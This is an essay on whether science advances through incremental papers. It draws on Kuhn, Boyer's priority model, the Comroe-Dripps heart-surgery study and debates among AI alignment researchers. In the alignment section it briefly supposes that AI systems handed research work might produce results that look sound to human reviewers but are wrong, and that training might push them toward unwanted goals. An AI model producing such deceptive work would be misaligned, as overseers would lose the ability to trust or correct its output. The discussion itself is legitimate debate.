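# Incremental publishing and scientific breakthroughs, with deep learning as a test case

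## What is claimed when people say science advances in small steps?

Incremental research extends or refines existing work without changing how a field approaches its problems. It might make a known method slightly more accurate or test an established drug on a new group of patients. A breakthrough changes what a field can do or how it works. Many people believe that science normally advances through an accumulation of small published results, which occasionally leads to a breakthrough. They often cite deep learning, the technique behind chatbots and most other current artificial intelligence, as a recent example.

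Bertrand Meyer, a computer scientist, defends incremental research on the blog of *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine. Meyer jokingly puts its share of all research at 99.97% and argues that the rare breakthroughs were often unplanned. The main example comes from program proving, the use of mathematics to show that software does what it should. In October 1968, while unpacking papers, Tony Hoare came across an obscure preprint by Robert Floyd on how to assign meanings to programs. Hoare published a reworking of the idea a year later, and Meyer describes the field's next four decades as more or less variations on it. Meyer suspects that a funding agency would have turned Hoare down for merely presenting Floyd's idea better.

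People who defend incremental publishing by saying that science advances in small steps are making three claims: that incremental work is common, that large advances come out of it, and that researchers should keep doing and publishing it. Any of these could be true while the others are false. Using deep learning as an example adds a fourth claim, about one field.

### Four claims

The frequency claim is that most papers are incremental. Few people dispute it, though the exact percentage would depend on how "incremental" is defined.

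The dependence claim is that breakthroughs could not have happened without the incremental papers. Fight Aging!'s *There is No Such Thing as a Scientific Breakthrough*, a post on a blog that campaigns for longevity research, puts a version of it strongly: had the people behind any great discovery never existed, one of several other groups would have finished the same work at around the same time. If that is right, discoverers are replaceable. It doesn't follow that the minor papers are irreplaceable, because the rival groups might all have been relying on one major paper and a new instrument. (The view that major advances rest on masses of minor work goes by the name of the Ortega hypothesis, and the view that they rest mainly on earlier major advances is the Newton hypothesis.)

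Dependence also comes in degrees. The philosopher of science Thomas Boyer (2013), in *Is a bird in the hand worth two in the bush?*, calls earlier results "fruitful" for a new one if the new one would have been harder to reach without them, measuring difficulty in something like working hours. People who argue for dependence tend to slide from claiming that a result would have taken two more years without the earlier work to claiming that it could not have happened, which is much harder to defend.

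Most papers in a field can be incremental without its breakthroughs depending on them, as an invented example shows. Suppose researchers who study glue publish 1,000 papers in ten years. Of these, 999 adjust known recipes and one describes a glue that sets under water, which transforms the trade. In one version, the inventor found the key compound by going through strength measurements scattered over 200 of the incremental papers. In another, the inventor was a dentist who had read none of them and started from a material already used for fillings. Incremental papers make up 99.9% of the total in both versions. Without them, the first inventor would not have found the glue, but the dentist would have found it just as soon. In a third version, the inventor needed only six of the 999 papers, and perhaps nobody could have said beforehand which six.

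The practice claim is that publishing small results is healthy for science. This is a judgement about benefits and harms, and the middle case shows how it can be false even when dependence holds. If the other 993 papers make the useful six hard to find, the field might do better with fewer. The claim could also be true without any breakthroughs, since a slightly safer anaesthetic is worth having for its own sake. The number of papers alone can't settle whether the claim is true. The essay *How AI could slow scientific progress* says the number of published papers doubles every 12 years, and warns against reading that growth as faster progress.

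The final claim is that deep learning, the test case, followed this pattern. Deep learning is a kind of machine learning, in which a program works out how to do a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The program is a neural network, a calculation arranged in layers, and "deep" means it has many of them. Each layer takes numbers from the one before and passes new numbers to the next.

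Training sets the network's internal numbers. A computer runs an example through the network, compares the output with the right answer, slightly adjusts the internal numbers in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Compute is the amount of calculation that training takes, usually counted in additions and multiplications. It complicates the case claim because a network can improve through a better method or through more compute, and only a better method could count as one of the small published improvements that the argument is about.

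### Why researchers publish small results

A finding starts as something smaller than a paper, such as a clean measurement. The researchers write it up with their method and the earlier work they used. In many fields they immediately post the manuscript on a preprint server such as arXiv, where volunteer moderators check that it meets minimum standards. They also send it to a journal or conference, whose editors ask other specialists to review it and then accept it, reject it or request changes. Later authors who draw on the paper list it in their references, and each listing counts as a citation. Citation counts measure influence only roughly, partly because authors also cite papers out of courtesy or to disagree, and because a citation doesn't show whether the later work could have been done without the earlier work.

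Reviewers reject findings that are too small, so every field has a rough minimum size for a publishable finding. Researchers half-jokingly call this the least publishable unit, the smallest amount of information that will make a paper in a peer-reviewed venue. This minimum changes over time. Boyer notes that before the first scientific journals appeared in the seventeenth century, the unit of publication was the book, whereas the physics journal *Physical Review* now prints "Brief Reports" alongside its regular articles.

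People also use the phrase to accuse researchers of salami slicing, which means cutting a single study into several papers to lengthen a publication list. FORRT's *Salami slicing*, a glossary entry on questionable research practices, explains that slicing damages meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, because readers cannot tell that several papers share one dataset and the same evidence may count more than once. Hill, in *Salami Slicing*, a guide for researchers at the University of Houston, adds that people who get used to looking at slices miss conclusions that the whole dataset would have supported. These criticisms don't apply to Hoare's paper, which built closely on Floyd's but was a complete piece of work. One can defend incremental research without defending slicing, although a simple count of papers doesn't distinguish between them.

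Career pressure explains some small papers, but scientists also publish early because credit for a discovery goes to whoever publishes it first, a convention that sociologists call the priority rule. Boyer's example is the laser. In the summer of 1958, Arthur Schawlow and Charles Townes had worked out how a laser would function but had not built one. They published the idea and applied for a patent. Gordon Gould filed a similar application the following March and lost because theirs came first. Publishing secured them credit for the idea, but it also set off a race among American laboratories to build a laser. Theodore Maiman won that race in May 1960, so publishing early probably kept Schawlow and Townes from building the first one.

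Boyer turned this trade-off into a model. Two scientists work along a chain of steps, and in each period each has the same probability *p* of completing the next step. The first to publish a step collects its reward, but publication also lifts the rival to the same point on the chain. If all steps are equally hard and equally rewarding, publishing each one immediately beats saving everything for the end, even for a scientist who cares only about personal credit. With two steps worth $v_1$ and $v_2$, holding back pays only when

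$$v_2 > \frac{2-p}{1-p}\,v_1$$

When research is hard, *p* is small, and secrecy is the better choice only if $v_2$ is more than about twice $v_1$. Suppose a rival always publishes at once. A scientist who has just finished step one can publish and get $v_1$ plus an even chance at $v_2$, an average of $v_1 + v_2/2$. A scientist who keeps quiet has an even chance of finishing step two before the rival finishes step one, and then collects both rewards. Otherwise the rival takes $v_1$ and the two race evenly for $v_2$. Keeping quiet therefore averages $v_1/2 + 3v_2/4$, which is higher when $v_2$ exceeds twice $v_1$. So the model predicts a steady flow of small papers where rewards are even, and secrecy where the next step carries a much larger reward.

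A model of science with only two scientists of equal ability is rather simple. The model in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science* (Heesen 2017) allows any number of competitors, who may work at different speeds, and steps that differ in difficulty. ("Communism" is the sociologist Robert Merton's name for the norm that findings belong to the whole community.) Scientists still benefit from sharing their results promptly, provided that credit is roughly proportional to difficulty.

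Surveys suggest that scientists have reasons both to share results early and to withhold them. *Prepublication disclosure of scientific results* (2018), a survey of 7,103 active faculty researchers, found that in seven of nine fields most researchers disclose results before publication. They do so to get feedback and credit and to attract collaborators, and in some fields also to deter others from working on exactly the same problem. American Scientist's *Sharing in Science* reports that about 30% of the academic scientists in another survey had withheld results from colleagues before publication at least once in the previous three years, mostly to protect their own or their students' ability to publish.

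Funding also creates opposing incentives. Many institutions count publications when they award jobs and grants, which rewards small papers. But in the research calls that Meyer quotes, the US National Science Foundation and the European Research Council ask for more ambitious work, and the American agency explicitly contrasts "significant progress" with "incremental progress on familiar problems". Meyer complains that applicants learn to overpromise. He recalls one proposal that received glowing reviews but was rejected on the grounds that the team was certain to succeed and so the work was not research.

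In Boyer's model, if a new journal accepted half-steps, scientists should publish half-steps. The model leaves out the effort of writing and reviewing more papers, and of finding the relevant ones afterwards, which keeps papers from shrinking indefinitely. AI tools have made writing papers easier. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited every author to two submissions a month. In its explanation, quoted by Gault (2026), it mentioned "thin papers of narrow scope" and salami papers.

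Opinion on the cap split along the same lines as opinion on the practice claim. Cutts (2026), in *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually*, separates publication from progress and asks whether publishing more slowly might help science progress. Avasthi (2026) objects that the amount of science entering the record now depends on how many hours volunteer moderators can spare, when it should depend on how much science people are doing. Both agree that the moderators are overwhelmed, but they disagree about whether the extra papers are worth having, which cannot be determined from submission counts.

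### Three senses of "small"

People who argue about whether an advance was incremental are often measuring different things. An advance can be small as an idea if it is close to what people already knew, small in effort if it took little labour or money, or small in effect if little changed afterwards. Effect can mean either the gain on some measure at the time or the influence on later work. Hoare's paper had an enormous influence, though Meyer describes its idea as modest.

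The Japanese bullet train combined a small idea with a huge effort. According to a comment on *What do paradigm shifts look like*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Japanese officials wanted a loan from the World Bank, which could fund infrastructure but not research. They successfully argued that the train put together existing inventions and so was nothing new.

An example from deep learning is AlexNet, the neural network known for its large improvement in image recognition in 2012. *Nature of progress in deep learning*, a post on the Progress Forum, points out that Yann LeCun would have found its design and training method extremely recognizable in 1989. The post credits thousands of engineers who made chips faster and hard drives bigger, and the people who built services to supply and clean the labels on the training images. AlexNet was therefore a small step in ideas but a breakthrough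 in measured performance. The effort behind it was modest if one counts only the people who wrote the program, but vast if one includes the work on chips.

Conversely, a radical idea can improve performance very little at first. The same LessWrong comment uses the economic historian Joel Mokyr's distinction between macroinventions, which are radical new ideas, and microinventions, which improve on what exists. Most macroinventions start out fairly inefficient, and a series of microinventions makes them useful. Anyone tracking only performance would therefore see little change when the macroinvention appeared and would credit the later gains to the microinventions.

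### Five ways small results could matter to breakthroughs

Even once "small" is defined, the dependence claim leaves open how incremental work is supposed to help. The LessWrong post lists five possibilities, framed in terms of paradigm shifts. MPR News' *What is a paradigm shift, anyway?* (2016) traces that phrase to Thomas Kuhn, who distinguished such upheavals from the incremental "normal science" between them. The list came from a practical worry in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, about whether researchers should pursue small measurable gains or back long shots. A version on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Historical investigation on the relation between incremental improvements and paradigm shifts*, proposes searching the history of AI and other sciences for the answer. Neither version describes in detail what to look for, and the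 five possibilities call for different evidence.

In the bleakest case, incremental research has no effect on when paradigm shifts happen. This would be supported by fields where minor work stopped, perhaps because of a war or a budget cut, and large advances continued at the usual rate. The post adds the condition that people can tell from the start which projects might cause a shift. If they can, grant reviewers' forecasts should match what the projects later achieved.

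A second possibility is that small improvements draw attention and money to a field, and some of the newcomers work on bolder things. If so, funding and headcount should rise after a run of visible gains, and breakthroughs should rise in proportion. That pattern would also fit other explanations, so a better test is a comparison with a programme that paid for bold work directly. If this explanation is right, such a programme should produce the same breakthroughs at the same time without the small papers.

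Small results might instead serve to reassure funders. Few agencies will pay for years without published results, so researchers spend part of their time on output that a funder can recognise. If this is right, scientists on long, secure grants should publish fewer small papers than similar scientists on short grants, and produce at least as many breakthroughs. Breakthroughs would then depend on small papers for funding but would not need to use their results, and more patient funders would remove that dependence.

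Accidental discovery is a different mechanism. Researchers set out to make a modest improvement and happen to find something deeper, and nobody can predict which projects will lead to such a discovery. The best evidence would be grant applications and laboratory notebooks that were written before the discovery and show a modest aim. Memoirs are weaker evidence because knowing the outcome changes how people remember their intentions. If most shifts happen this way, they depend on many people attempting small things, but they may not depend on the small papers those people published earlier. Accident is therefore a better argument for doing incremental research than for publishing all of it.

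Only the last possibility matches what most people seem to mean by dependence, which is that a breakthrough cannot happen until certain incremental results exist, however much talent or money is available. Evidence for this would be an earlier attempt at the same breakthrough that failed because a particular part was missing, followed by success soon after someone supplied the part. Several groups independently making the breakthrough at once would also support the claim, provided they had all been waiting for a body of minor results. The LessWrong commenter, a machine learning student and self-described amateur in economic history, thinks high-pressure steam engines fit well because they had to wait for better metallurgy and more precise boring. The commenter thinks medicine fits badly because vaccination and clean water brought real gains, but further progress stalled until germ theory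 arrived, largely from microbiology. The commenter concludes that both patterns occur quite often.

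## Do small steps add up to revolutions, or must a new framework come first?

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn (1962) argued that small results make revolutions possible, but that no revolution is just a sum of them. His account depends on paradigms, which are achievements that a whole field recognises and that supply model problems and solutions for a time. Physicists learned from Newton's mechanics, for example, which questions were worth asking and what a good answer looked like.

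### From rival schools to revolution

A field starts without a paradigm. In the first half of the eighteenth century there were almost as many views of electricity as important experimenters. Some thought attraction was the basic effect, others thought electricity was a fluid that ran through conductors, and each group struggled to explain effects that another group explained easily. With no agreement about what matters, researchers in such a field collect whatever facts are easy to get. Kuhn mentions seventeenth-century catalogues that list heating by mixture, which later proved revealing, alongside the warmth of dung heaps. Every author had to build the subject from its foundations, usually in a book.

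The researchers who thought electricity was a fluid tried to store it in a glass of water, and some received severe shocks. Their experiments led to the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar was the best argument for his theory, which became the field's first paradigm. Researchers who share a paradigm can leave the foundations to textbooks and write brief articles for colleagues who already accept them. If Kuhn is right, the short incremental paper is a product of the framework, because before a framework exists, researchers have no agreed foundations to add to.

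Once a field has a paradigm, most of its researchers do normal science. They measure quantities that the paradigm has shown to matter, such as the positions of stars, and they build equipment to compare predictions with nature. They also fill in what the theory leaves open. Newton's work implied that a single constant fixes the strength of gravity everywhere, but for a century nobody built an apparatus that could measure it, and physicists kept refining the measurement long afterward. Kuhn considered such work difficult. Euler, Lagrange, Laplace and Gauss did some of their most brilliant work on matching Newton's theory more closely to the observed sky.

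Every paradigm has a few results that don't fit, which Kuhn called anomalies. Researchers usually expect to deal with them later, and often do. A crisis starts when the best people in the field keep failing to resolve them. Astronomers who followed Ptolemy put the earth at the centre and had the planets move on compounded circles. They could always remove an error by adjusting a circle, but another error then tended to show up elsewhere, and the system became complicated much faster than it became accurate. Chemists were in a similar state by the early 1770s. They explained burning as the release of a substance they called phlogiston, and there were almost as many versions of the theory as there were chemists working on gases. They were also finding more and more materials that gained weight when roasted, although a material that releases a substance should get lighter.

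In a crisis, researchers try experiments just to see what will happen, and they start arguing about philosophy. Eventually someone, usually very young or new to the field, proposes another framework. If enough of the profession adopts it, normal science resumes under it. The change isn't cumulative, because the new framework contradicts the old one. Chemists who accepted Lavoisier's oxygen theory, for example, had to give up phlogiston. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Revolutions* (2009) adds that a new paradigm rarely solves every problem that the old one seemed to solve, so a field can lose explanations as well as gain them.

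Whether a discovery counts as a revolution also depends on a scientist's field. Astronomers could treat X-rays as one more fact, but for physicists who worked with cathode ray tubes, X-rays meant that something had been wrong with their normal research.

### How routine work exposes anomalies

Kuhn argues that normal science leads to revolutions even though scientists doing it don't look for surprises and often resist them. To explain why, he describes an experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman showed people playing cards, a few of which were impossible, such as a red six of spades. At short exposures, people confidently took these for normal cards. At longer exposures they began to hesitate, and most of them eventually saw what was wrong. Even at forty times the exposure that normal cards needed, more than 10% of the impossible cards went unidentified.

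People notice that something is wrong only if they know what to expect, and in science, knowing that precisely can take decades of routine work. If astronomers can predict a planet's position only to within two degrees, they learn nothing from an error of half a degree. Once routine work has narrowed the prediction to within a tenth of a degree, the same error is an anomaly. Routine work also produces the instruments, which scientists build to measure what they expect to find. Few would build them without confidence in the paradigm.

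Kuhn thought that scientists' stubbornness in defending a theory is useful. If they dropped a theory at the first anomaly, they would constantly be chasing errors and flukes. Because they hold on to it, the anomalies that finally overturn it have survived many attempts to explain them away. As evidence that normal science prepares the way for breakthroughs, he pointed out that several laboratories often make the same discovery at once. This is only suggestive, since simultaneous discoverers may owe little to the minor papers.

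Of the five ways small results might matter to breakthroughs, this is closest to accidental discovery. But here earlier papers matter as well as the people doing the work, because the papers supply the expectation that a new observation violates. The argument favours small papers that make a prediction precise enough to fail, so it doesn't cover splitting one dataset into four papers, which makes no prediction more precise.

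### Objections from Popper, Watkins and Toulmin

Lakatos and Musgrave collected several early replies to Kuhn in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970). Karl Popper's was the angriest. He held that science consists of bold conjectures and serious attempts to refute them. He agreed that normal science exists and thanked Kuhn for pointing it out. But he thought normal scientists had been taught badly, learning to apply a technique without asking why it worked, and that it would be dangerous if they became typical.

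Popper also disputed the history. Darwin was hardly a revolutionary before he published his theory of evolution, yet his account of the *Beagle* voyage is full of new and fundamental problems and competing guesses about how to solve them. Not every field has had one dominant theory at a time, either. At least three theories of matter have competed since antiquity, and Popper thought the competition had been fruitful. He found that the pattern of one dominant theory interrupted by revolutions fits astronomy fairly well, but not biology since Darwin and Pasteur.

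Popper and Kuhn were closer on stubbornness than this suggests. Popper wrote in Lakatos and Musgrave's collection that science needs some dogmatism, because researchers who abandon a theory at the first criticism never learn how strong it was. A field can contain both people who push the accepted theory as far as it will go and people who attack it. For the field as a whole, the disagreement is largely about what share of researchers should do each, and neither man offered a way to calculate it.

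John Watkins, a philosopher on Popper's side, found a gap in Kuhn's theory if it is taken literally. If scientists working under one paradigm cannot seriously entertain another, nobody can spend the years it takes to build a rival. The physicist and historian Pierre Duhem had shown that one component of Newton's theory, the inverse-square law of gravity, took many centuries to develop, from Aristotle's belief that objects naturally move towards the earth's centre through work by Copernicus, Kepler and Hooke. Watkins concluded that heretical thinking must go on for a long time during supposedly normal periods. So a new framework can itself develop in small steps, separate from the puzzle-solving that wears down the old one.

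Stephen Toulmin, also in Lakatos and Musgrave's collection, objected that revolutions themselves consist of smaller changes. He compared Kuhn with the nineteenth-century geologists who explained breaks in the fossil record by catastrophes that natural law could not explain. One of them, Louis Agassiz, had to keep adding smaller catastrophes until they looked like ordinary geology. Toulmin thought the same was happening to scientific revolutions. Many physicists worked from 1890 to 1930, through the change from Newton to Einstein, and they could give reasons for changing their minds rather than describing a sudden conversion.

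Toulmin proposed that science changes through a process like natural selection rather than through revolutions. On this view, scientists suggest many variants of the current theories, and the few that survive add up to large changes. It doesn't follow that most small papers contribute, since most variants die out.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Brad Wray replies to Toulmin that a revolution can be gradual, because what makes a change revolutionary is how thoroughly it changes a community. This reply keeps the term "revolution" but gives up the sharp contrast between normal and revolutionary periods. Citation data might show whether that contrast exists. Kuhn suggested looking for sudden shifts in the literature that researchers cite. During normal science, according to *Revolutionary discoveries and the disruption index*, recent papers should build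 directly on earlier foundational work. If Toulmin is right, citation shifts should come in every size, with no clear gap between the small ones and the large ones.

Published papers can make work on fundamental ideas look incremental. The historian L. Pearce Williams pointed out in Lakatos and Musgrave's collection that Michael Faraday's papers on electricity from the 1830s look like perfect normal science, with each step following from the last. But Faraday's diary and letters show that he had been testing fundamental ideas about matter and force since 1821.

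### How many revolutions fit?

In *Revolutionary Science* (2016), the microbiologists Casadevall and Fang compared Kuhn's account with a list of 25 revolutions, from the sun-centred solar system to PCR, a method for copying short stretches of DNA. They count a breakthrough as revolutionary if it greatly advances understanding, launches a new field and strongly influences others. This test is strict enough to exclude reverse transcriptase, an enzyme whose discovery won a Nobel Prize, because it launched no new discipline.

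Some cases fit well. Before biologists accepted viruses, and later prions (infectious proteins), anomalous observations had piled up until the existing framework was in crisis. But Casadevall and Fang find no such crisis before the theory of evolution, the germ theory of disease or the discovery that genes consist of DNA. They conclude that the revolutions on their list have no common structure.

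Casadevall and Fang's best counterexample is the discovery of the double helix. In the early 1950s several groups were trying to find a structure for DNA that agreed with its known chemistry and with X-ray images, a typical puzzle of normal science. James Watson and Francis Crick made false starts. They got help from Rosalind Franklin's unpublished X-ray data, and from a chemist in Watson's office who noticed that they were using the wrong chemical forms of DNA's building blocks. Casadevall and Fang think another group would almost certainly have found the structure if Watson and Crick had not. If so, a revolution in biology came out of ordinary puzzle-solving, with no crisis beforehand.

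PCR also grew out of established results. Other researchers had published the concept more than a decade earlier, and the technique needed a heat-resistant enzyme from a microbe that someone else had already isolated. These small results supplied the parts for PCR rather than only exposing a problem. At least for new techniques, this supports the dependence claim more strongly than anything in Kuhn's cycle does.

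The list can't show how common each pattern is. Casadevall and Fang admit that their choices are somewhat subjective. They also label 17 of the 25 revolutions experimental and only five purely conceptual, whereas Kuhn was mostly concerned with changes of theory. They argue that revolutionary and ordinary science cannot differ fundamentally, because nobody can tell them apart at the moment of discovery. That doesn't follow, since a fundamental difference may become visible only later.

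The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that virtually nobody who studies science accepts Kuhn's model as correct in detail. But the point about precision doesn't depend on the whole model, because routine work can expose anomalies in some fields even if revolutions in others start differently.

### Does work in AI alignment accumulate?

People who work on AI alignment often call their field preparadigmatic, and they disagree about whether small results are worth much in such a field. Nate Soares, an alignment researcher, thinks his colleagues' work doesn't "stack", meaning that a team with four times as many skilled people wouldn't finish in about a quarter of the time. He says each talented newcomer sets off in a new direction and hardly speeds up the people already there, though collaborators and support staff might make one leading researcher twice as fast. This is much like research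 on electricity before Franklin, when every author started again from the foundations.

Soares thinks this is healthy and probably how many fields begin, but it worries him because time may be short. In his toy model, every leading researcher's approach would work after 30 years of study, so the field needs 30 years however many people join. He grants that real approaches differ in length, so adding researchers does help. If each approach takes between 10 and 50 years, with every length equally likely, one researcher needs 30 years on average and the fastest of four needs 18. If four people could divide the work perfectly, they would finish a 30-year project in seven and a half years.

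Soares also suggests that a later generation may see a solution only because it grew up with the partial successes and failures of earlier attempts. He thinks this has happened regularly in mathematics and physics. If he is right, work can add up even when later results don't build directly on earlier ones, because a failed programme may teach the next generation even if it speeds up no one now. A commenter estimates that demanding new fields take 30 to 40 years to become normal science, and cannot think of any group that has sped up the process.

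John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, has argued that work on a subproblem is valuable if the result will still be useful once somebody has solved the central problem. But the solution may change which subproblems matter. Suppose a town wants to cross a river but hasn't decided how. An engineer who spends a year designing anchors for suspension cables will have wasted it if the town digs a tunnel, while a survey of the riverbed would be useful either way. Researchers who can't yet see the solution should therefore look for results that would be useful under many different solutions. Wentworth thinks that most results within a current paradigm won't carry over to the next one unless somebody chooses them with that in mind.

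A critic replied that many fields don't have one hard central problem. Medicine, mechanical engineering, computer chess and AI capabilities advance mostly through small improvements to components. One person can improve an AI system's training data while another improves the network's design or the chips, and the gains mostly multiply, so five independent improvements of 10% give a total gain of about 61%.

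Wentworth answered that deep learning looks like this because its central problem has already been solved, leaving only small pieces. The critic had two good responses. First, most of the productive work still goes into small pieces, even if it needed an earlier change of paradigm. Second, many people in deep learning did not recognise that the central problem had been solved, and some may still not. Alignment researchers could be in the same position, in which case it would be reasonable to bet on existing methods before anyone can prove they are enough.

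A mechanical engineer who joined the discussion described something in between. When a team designs a surgical robot, the hard part is usually finding out what the robot has to do, because even the best design is useless if the requirements are wrong. Robotics as a whole advances more through many small improvements, but in any five-year period one or two bottlenecks tend to hold the field back. Gearboxes were a bottleneck until they became good enough, and later it was processing delays or motor power. By this account, small improvements are valuable if they address the current bottleneck.

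The two sides also disagree about timing. Wentworth thinks alignment will obviously need a new paradigm before anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The critic thinks current methods might be enough to let researchers hand the remaining work to AI systems. The critic suggests that using those methods carefully might cut the risk from handing over to a superintelligence to about 25%, which is still high. Wentworth objects that the systems might produce research that looks fine to a human reader but is wrong. A safe handover would require people to tell the difference, which he regards as a large part of the original problem.

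### Do hard problems need a compelling insight?

Richard Ngo, who also works on alignment, proposes a test for claimed solutions to hard scientific problems. Someone who has made a breakthrough should be able to explain its key insight so that listeners agree it would be a big insight if true, even if they don't believe it yet. Ngo's best examples are Einstein's ideas that time is relative and that gravity is equivalent to acceleration. He reviewed eight ideas behind existing alignment proposals and judged none of them powerful enough to solve the hard version of the problem.

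Ngo himself gives counterexamples. A reader seeing Alan Turing's abstract computing machine for the first time could reasonably have wondered whether it was important or merely complicated. Physicists at first saw quantisation, the idea that energy comes in fixed amounts, as a trick to make the equations work.

One commenter thinks Ngo's test suffers from hindsight bias. The commenter predicts that the history of any great insight, traced back far enough, will include a crucial step that didn't look like the right sort of idea. Researchers who used the test to decide what to work on would reject these productive mistakes. Ngo largely accepted this. He mainly wanted researchers to say whether they think they have an insight that could solve the problem or are just working on the best lead they have.

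Another commenter rejects the comparison with physics, arguing that alignment is engineering because its aim is to make something. Engineers, the commenter says, reached space by improving and combining many components, without any special insight. Ngo had allowed for this possibility but doubts it because alignment may be adversarial, in that training that pushes a system towards general intelligence may also push it towards goals that people don't want. He fears that small improvements in alignment can lead to proposals whose flaws are just harder to see, whereas in machine learning they usually produce better scores.

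There is still a good case for incremental empirical work. Another participant in these debates pointed out that people reason badly through long chains of abstract argument if they never check them against the world. Experiments provide that check. Ngo himself lists continued empirical and engineering work, while watching for new phenomena, as one way to find the missing insights. Kuhn valued normal science for a similar reason, although alignment researchers have fewer precise predictions for an anomaly to violate.

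Wentworth worries that visible results attract people to easy problems. He imagines one researcher who works for months on a hard problem, realises she has made no headway and leaves the field, while a colleague on an easier problem gets small, tangible results and stays. Eventually the field consists of people working on easy problems. Someone who works on the easier problems replied that Wentworth was far too confident that the easier approaches would fail, and that people give up on step-by-step work at the first obstacle.

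The history of machine learning gives both sides reason for caution. For years many researchers dismissed the idea of simply making neural networks larger, and some argued that the networks were only matching surface patterns, but the work turned out to matter a great deal. A commenter suggests that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network, may be in a similar position now. Wentworth agreed that interpretability would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have.

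### Which premises could history test?

Wentworth's claim that results rarely survive a change of paradigm can be tested, and the early evidence is mixed. Kuhn notes that navigators and engineers can still use Ptolemy's system as an approximation for the stars, and Casadevall and Fang point out that Newton's mechanics got people to the moon after Einstein had shown its limits. But these are famous cases of survival, so a fair test would take a random sample of papers from just before a revolution and count the ones that researchers still used afterwards. It would also have to check whether any of them helped someone find the new framework, because a result can survive a revolution without having contributed to it.

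Historians could also check whether fields that now advance through small improvements all had a central breakthrough first. They would need to decide in advance what counts as each field's central problem. Otherwise, someone could say that any field doing well must have already solved its central problem, and no evidence could disprove the claim.

The estimate that fields need 30 to 40 years to mature is easier to check, if people agree on when a field begins and what maturity means. Casadevall and Fang estimate that revolutions took from five years to more than a century to have an impact, with about ten years for DNA. Impact is different from maturity, but the range makes a fixed timetable seem doubtful. The idea that founders work alone is also doubtful. According to figures cited in the alignment debate, Darwin sent at least 7,591 letters in his lifetime and Einstein more than 14,500,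 although nobody in the debate knew how many were about science.

Ngo's test requires documents from before the outcome was known, and two cases in Casadevall and Fang support different conclusions. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents move. The idea was compelling and passes the test, since anyone could see that it would be important if true. But Wegener could not explain how continents move, and the idea needed more evidence, which came half a century later from measurements of the spreading sea floor. Gregor Mendel's work on heredity also contained a compelling idea and founded genetics, but hardly anyone noticed it at first. Other authors cited it fewer than five times in the nineteenth century.

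We can't tell from history whether alignment will turn out to be more like genetics or more like building rockets. Ngo's claim that alignment is adversarial is also empirical, but only experiments on AI systems can test it.

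## How did breakthroughs come about in medicine, engineering and mathematics?

In the 1960s and 1970s, two American studies traced successful technologies back to the research behind them and reached nearly opposite conclusions. Both were part of a debate about whether governments should pay for basic research, which scientists do to understand something rather than solve a practical problem.

In the earlier study, Project Hindsight, a team of scientists and engineers working for the US Department of Defense examined how 20 weapons were developed, including the Polaris missile and the M 102 howitzer. Their interim report of 1966 concluded that university research had contributed very little. Scientists had contributed most when they worked towards a definite mission, and discoveries came into use soonest in areas that a sponsor had targeted. *Ben Franklin and Open Heart Surgery* (Comroe and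 Dripps, 1974) points out how much earlier science the team took for granted. By the team's own account, only a small fraction of the advances could have happened without the discovery of nuclear fission in 1939 and the physics and mathematics that existed by the 1930s. So Hindsight showed at most that weapons designers needed little recent university research.

### What open-heart surgery needed

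Julius Comroe, a physiologist, and Robert Dripps, an anaesthetist, doubted that lessons from weapons applied to medicine, and thought scientists were wrong to defend basic research with favourite anecdotes. They asked physicians and surgeons which advances in heart and lung medicine since 1945 had most helped their patients. They then traced the top ten backwards, asking what somebody had to learn before each step was possible.

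Open-heart surgery came first on almost every list. While a surgeon repairs the heart, a machine has to pump the patient's blood and add oxygen to it. John Gibbon started work on such a machine in 1934, the year that pure heparin, a drug that stops blood clotting, became available. No pump would have worked without an anticoagulant. Two researchers in Toronto had set out to purify heparin because physiologists wanted it for experiments, and they were not thinking of heart surgery. The machine also required knowledge of blood groups, ways of storing blood and new plastics. Comroe and Dripps list 25 bodies of knowledge that the operation required, including wound healing and the measurement of the heart's electrical activity. They trace the latter back to Benjamin Franklin's work on lightning in 1752.

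They compare the surgeon to a climber who seems to have leapt to the top of Everest but actually walked up the back, on steps that thousands of earlier workers had cut. The comparison illustrates the Ortega hypothesis, but the figures that made their study famous test a different claim.

Accounts of those figures differ because Comroe and Dripps published two sets. According to *From Bedside to Bench* (Grant, Green and Mason, 2003), the 1976 paper in *Science* gives 4,000 articles examined, 2,500 selected for special consideration and 529 chosen as "key", while a longer 1977 report gives 6,000, 3,400 and 663. Grant and colleagues assume that the extra year allowed for further analysis and late replies. In the 1976 version, 62% of the entries for key articles were basic research, and 41% of the articles were by researchers who had shown no interest in any clinical problem. That second share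 ranged from 16% for the prevention of polio to 56% for new diagnostic methods.

These percentages compare basic with clinical research, not small results with large ones. Comroe and Dripps counted an article as key if it had an important effect on later research or reported something essential to the advance. They had already set aside more than 3,400 of the 4,000 articles as less important before calculating the percentages. The study shows that advances in heart medicine drew on many fields, often in ways nobody had planned. But it fits both the Newton and Ortega hypotheses, since the 529 key articles might all have been fairly major.

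### Can anyone say which papers were essential?

In 1987 Richard Smith, a medical editor at the *British Medical Journal*, called the study unscientific. He couldn't tell how Comroe and Dripps had chosen the 40 physicians who drew up the first list, how many of the specialists they approached had replied, or how they had counted the votes. Speaking of Research, a site that defends animal research, accepts that the paper lacked detail but regards the omissions as minor flaws that a careful repeat of the study could fix.

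Grant and colleagues tried to repeat the analysis for the intensive care of newborn babies and had to give up. They could choose the advances, with mechanical ventilation ranked first in a survey of British staff, but they could not settle what counted as "essential" to each one. A strict definition gave every advance the same uninformative history of a basic discovery followed by animal trials, human trials and clinical practice, while a looser one left the history with no natural limit. For example, doctors had known for some time that steroids given before a premature birth help the baby's lungs, but they adopted the treatment widely only after a meta-analysis combined the earlier trials. The statistical method for combining trials was therefore essential to the treatment, although few people would look for it in a history of lung medicine.

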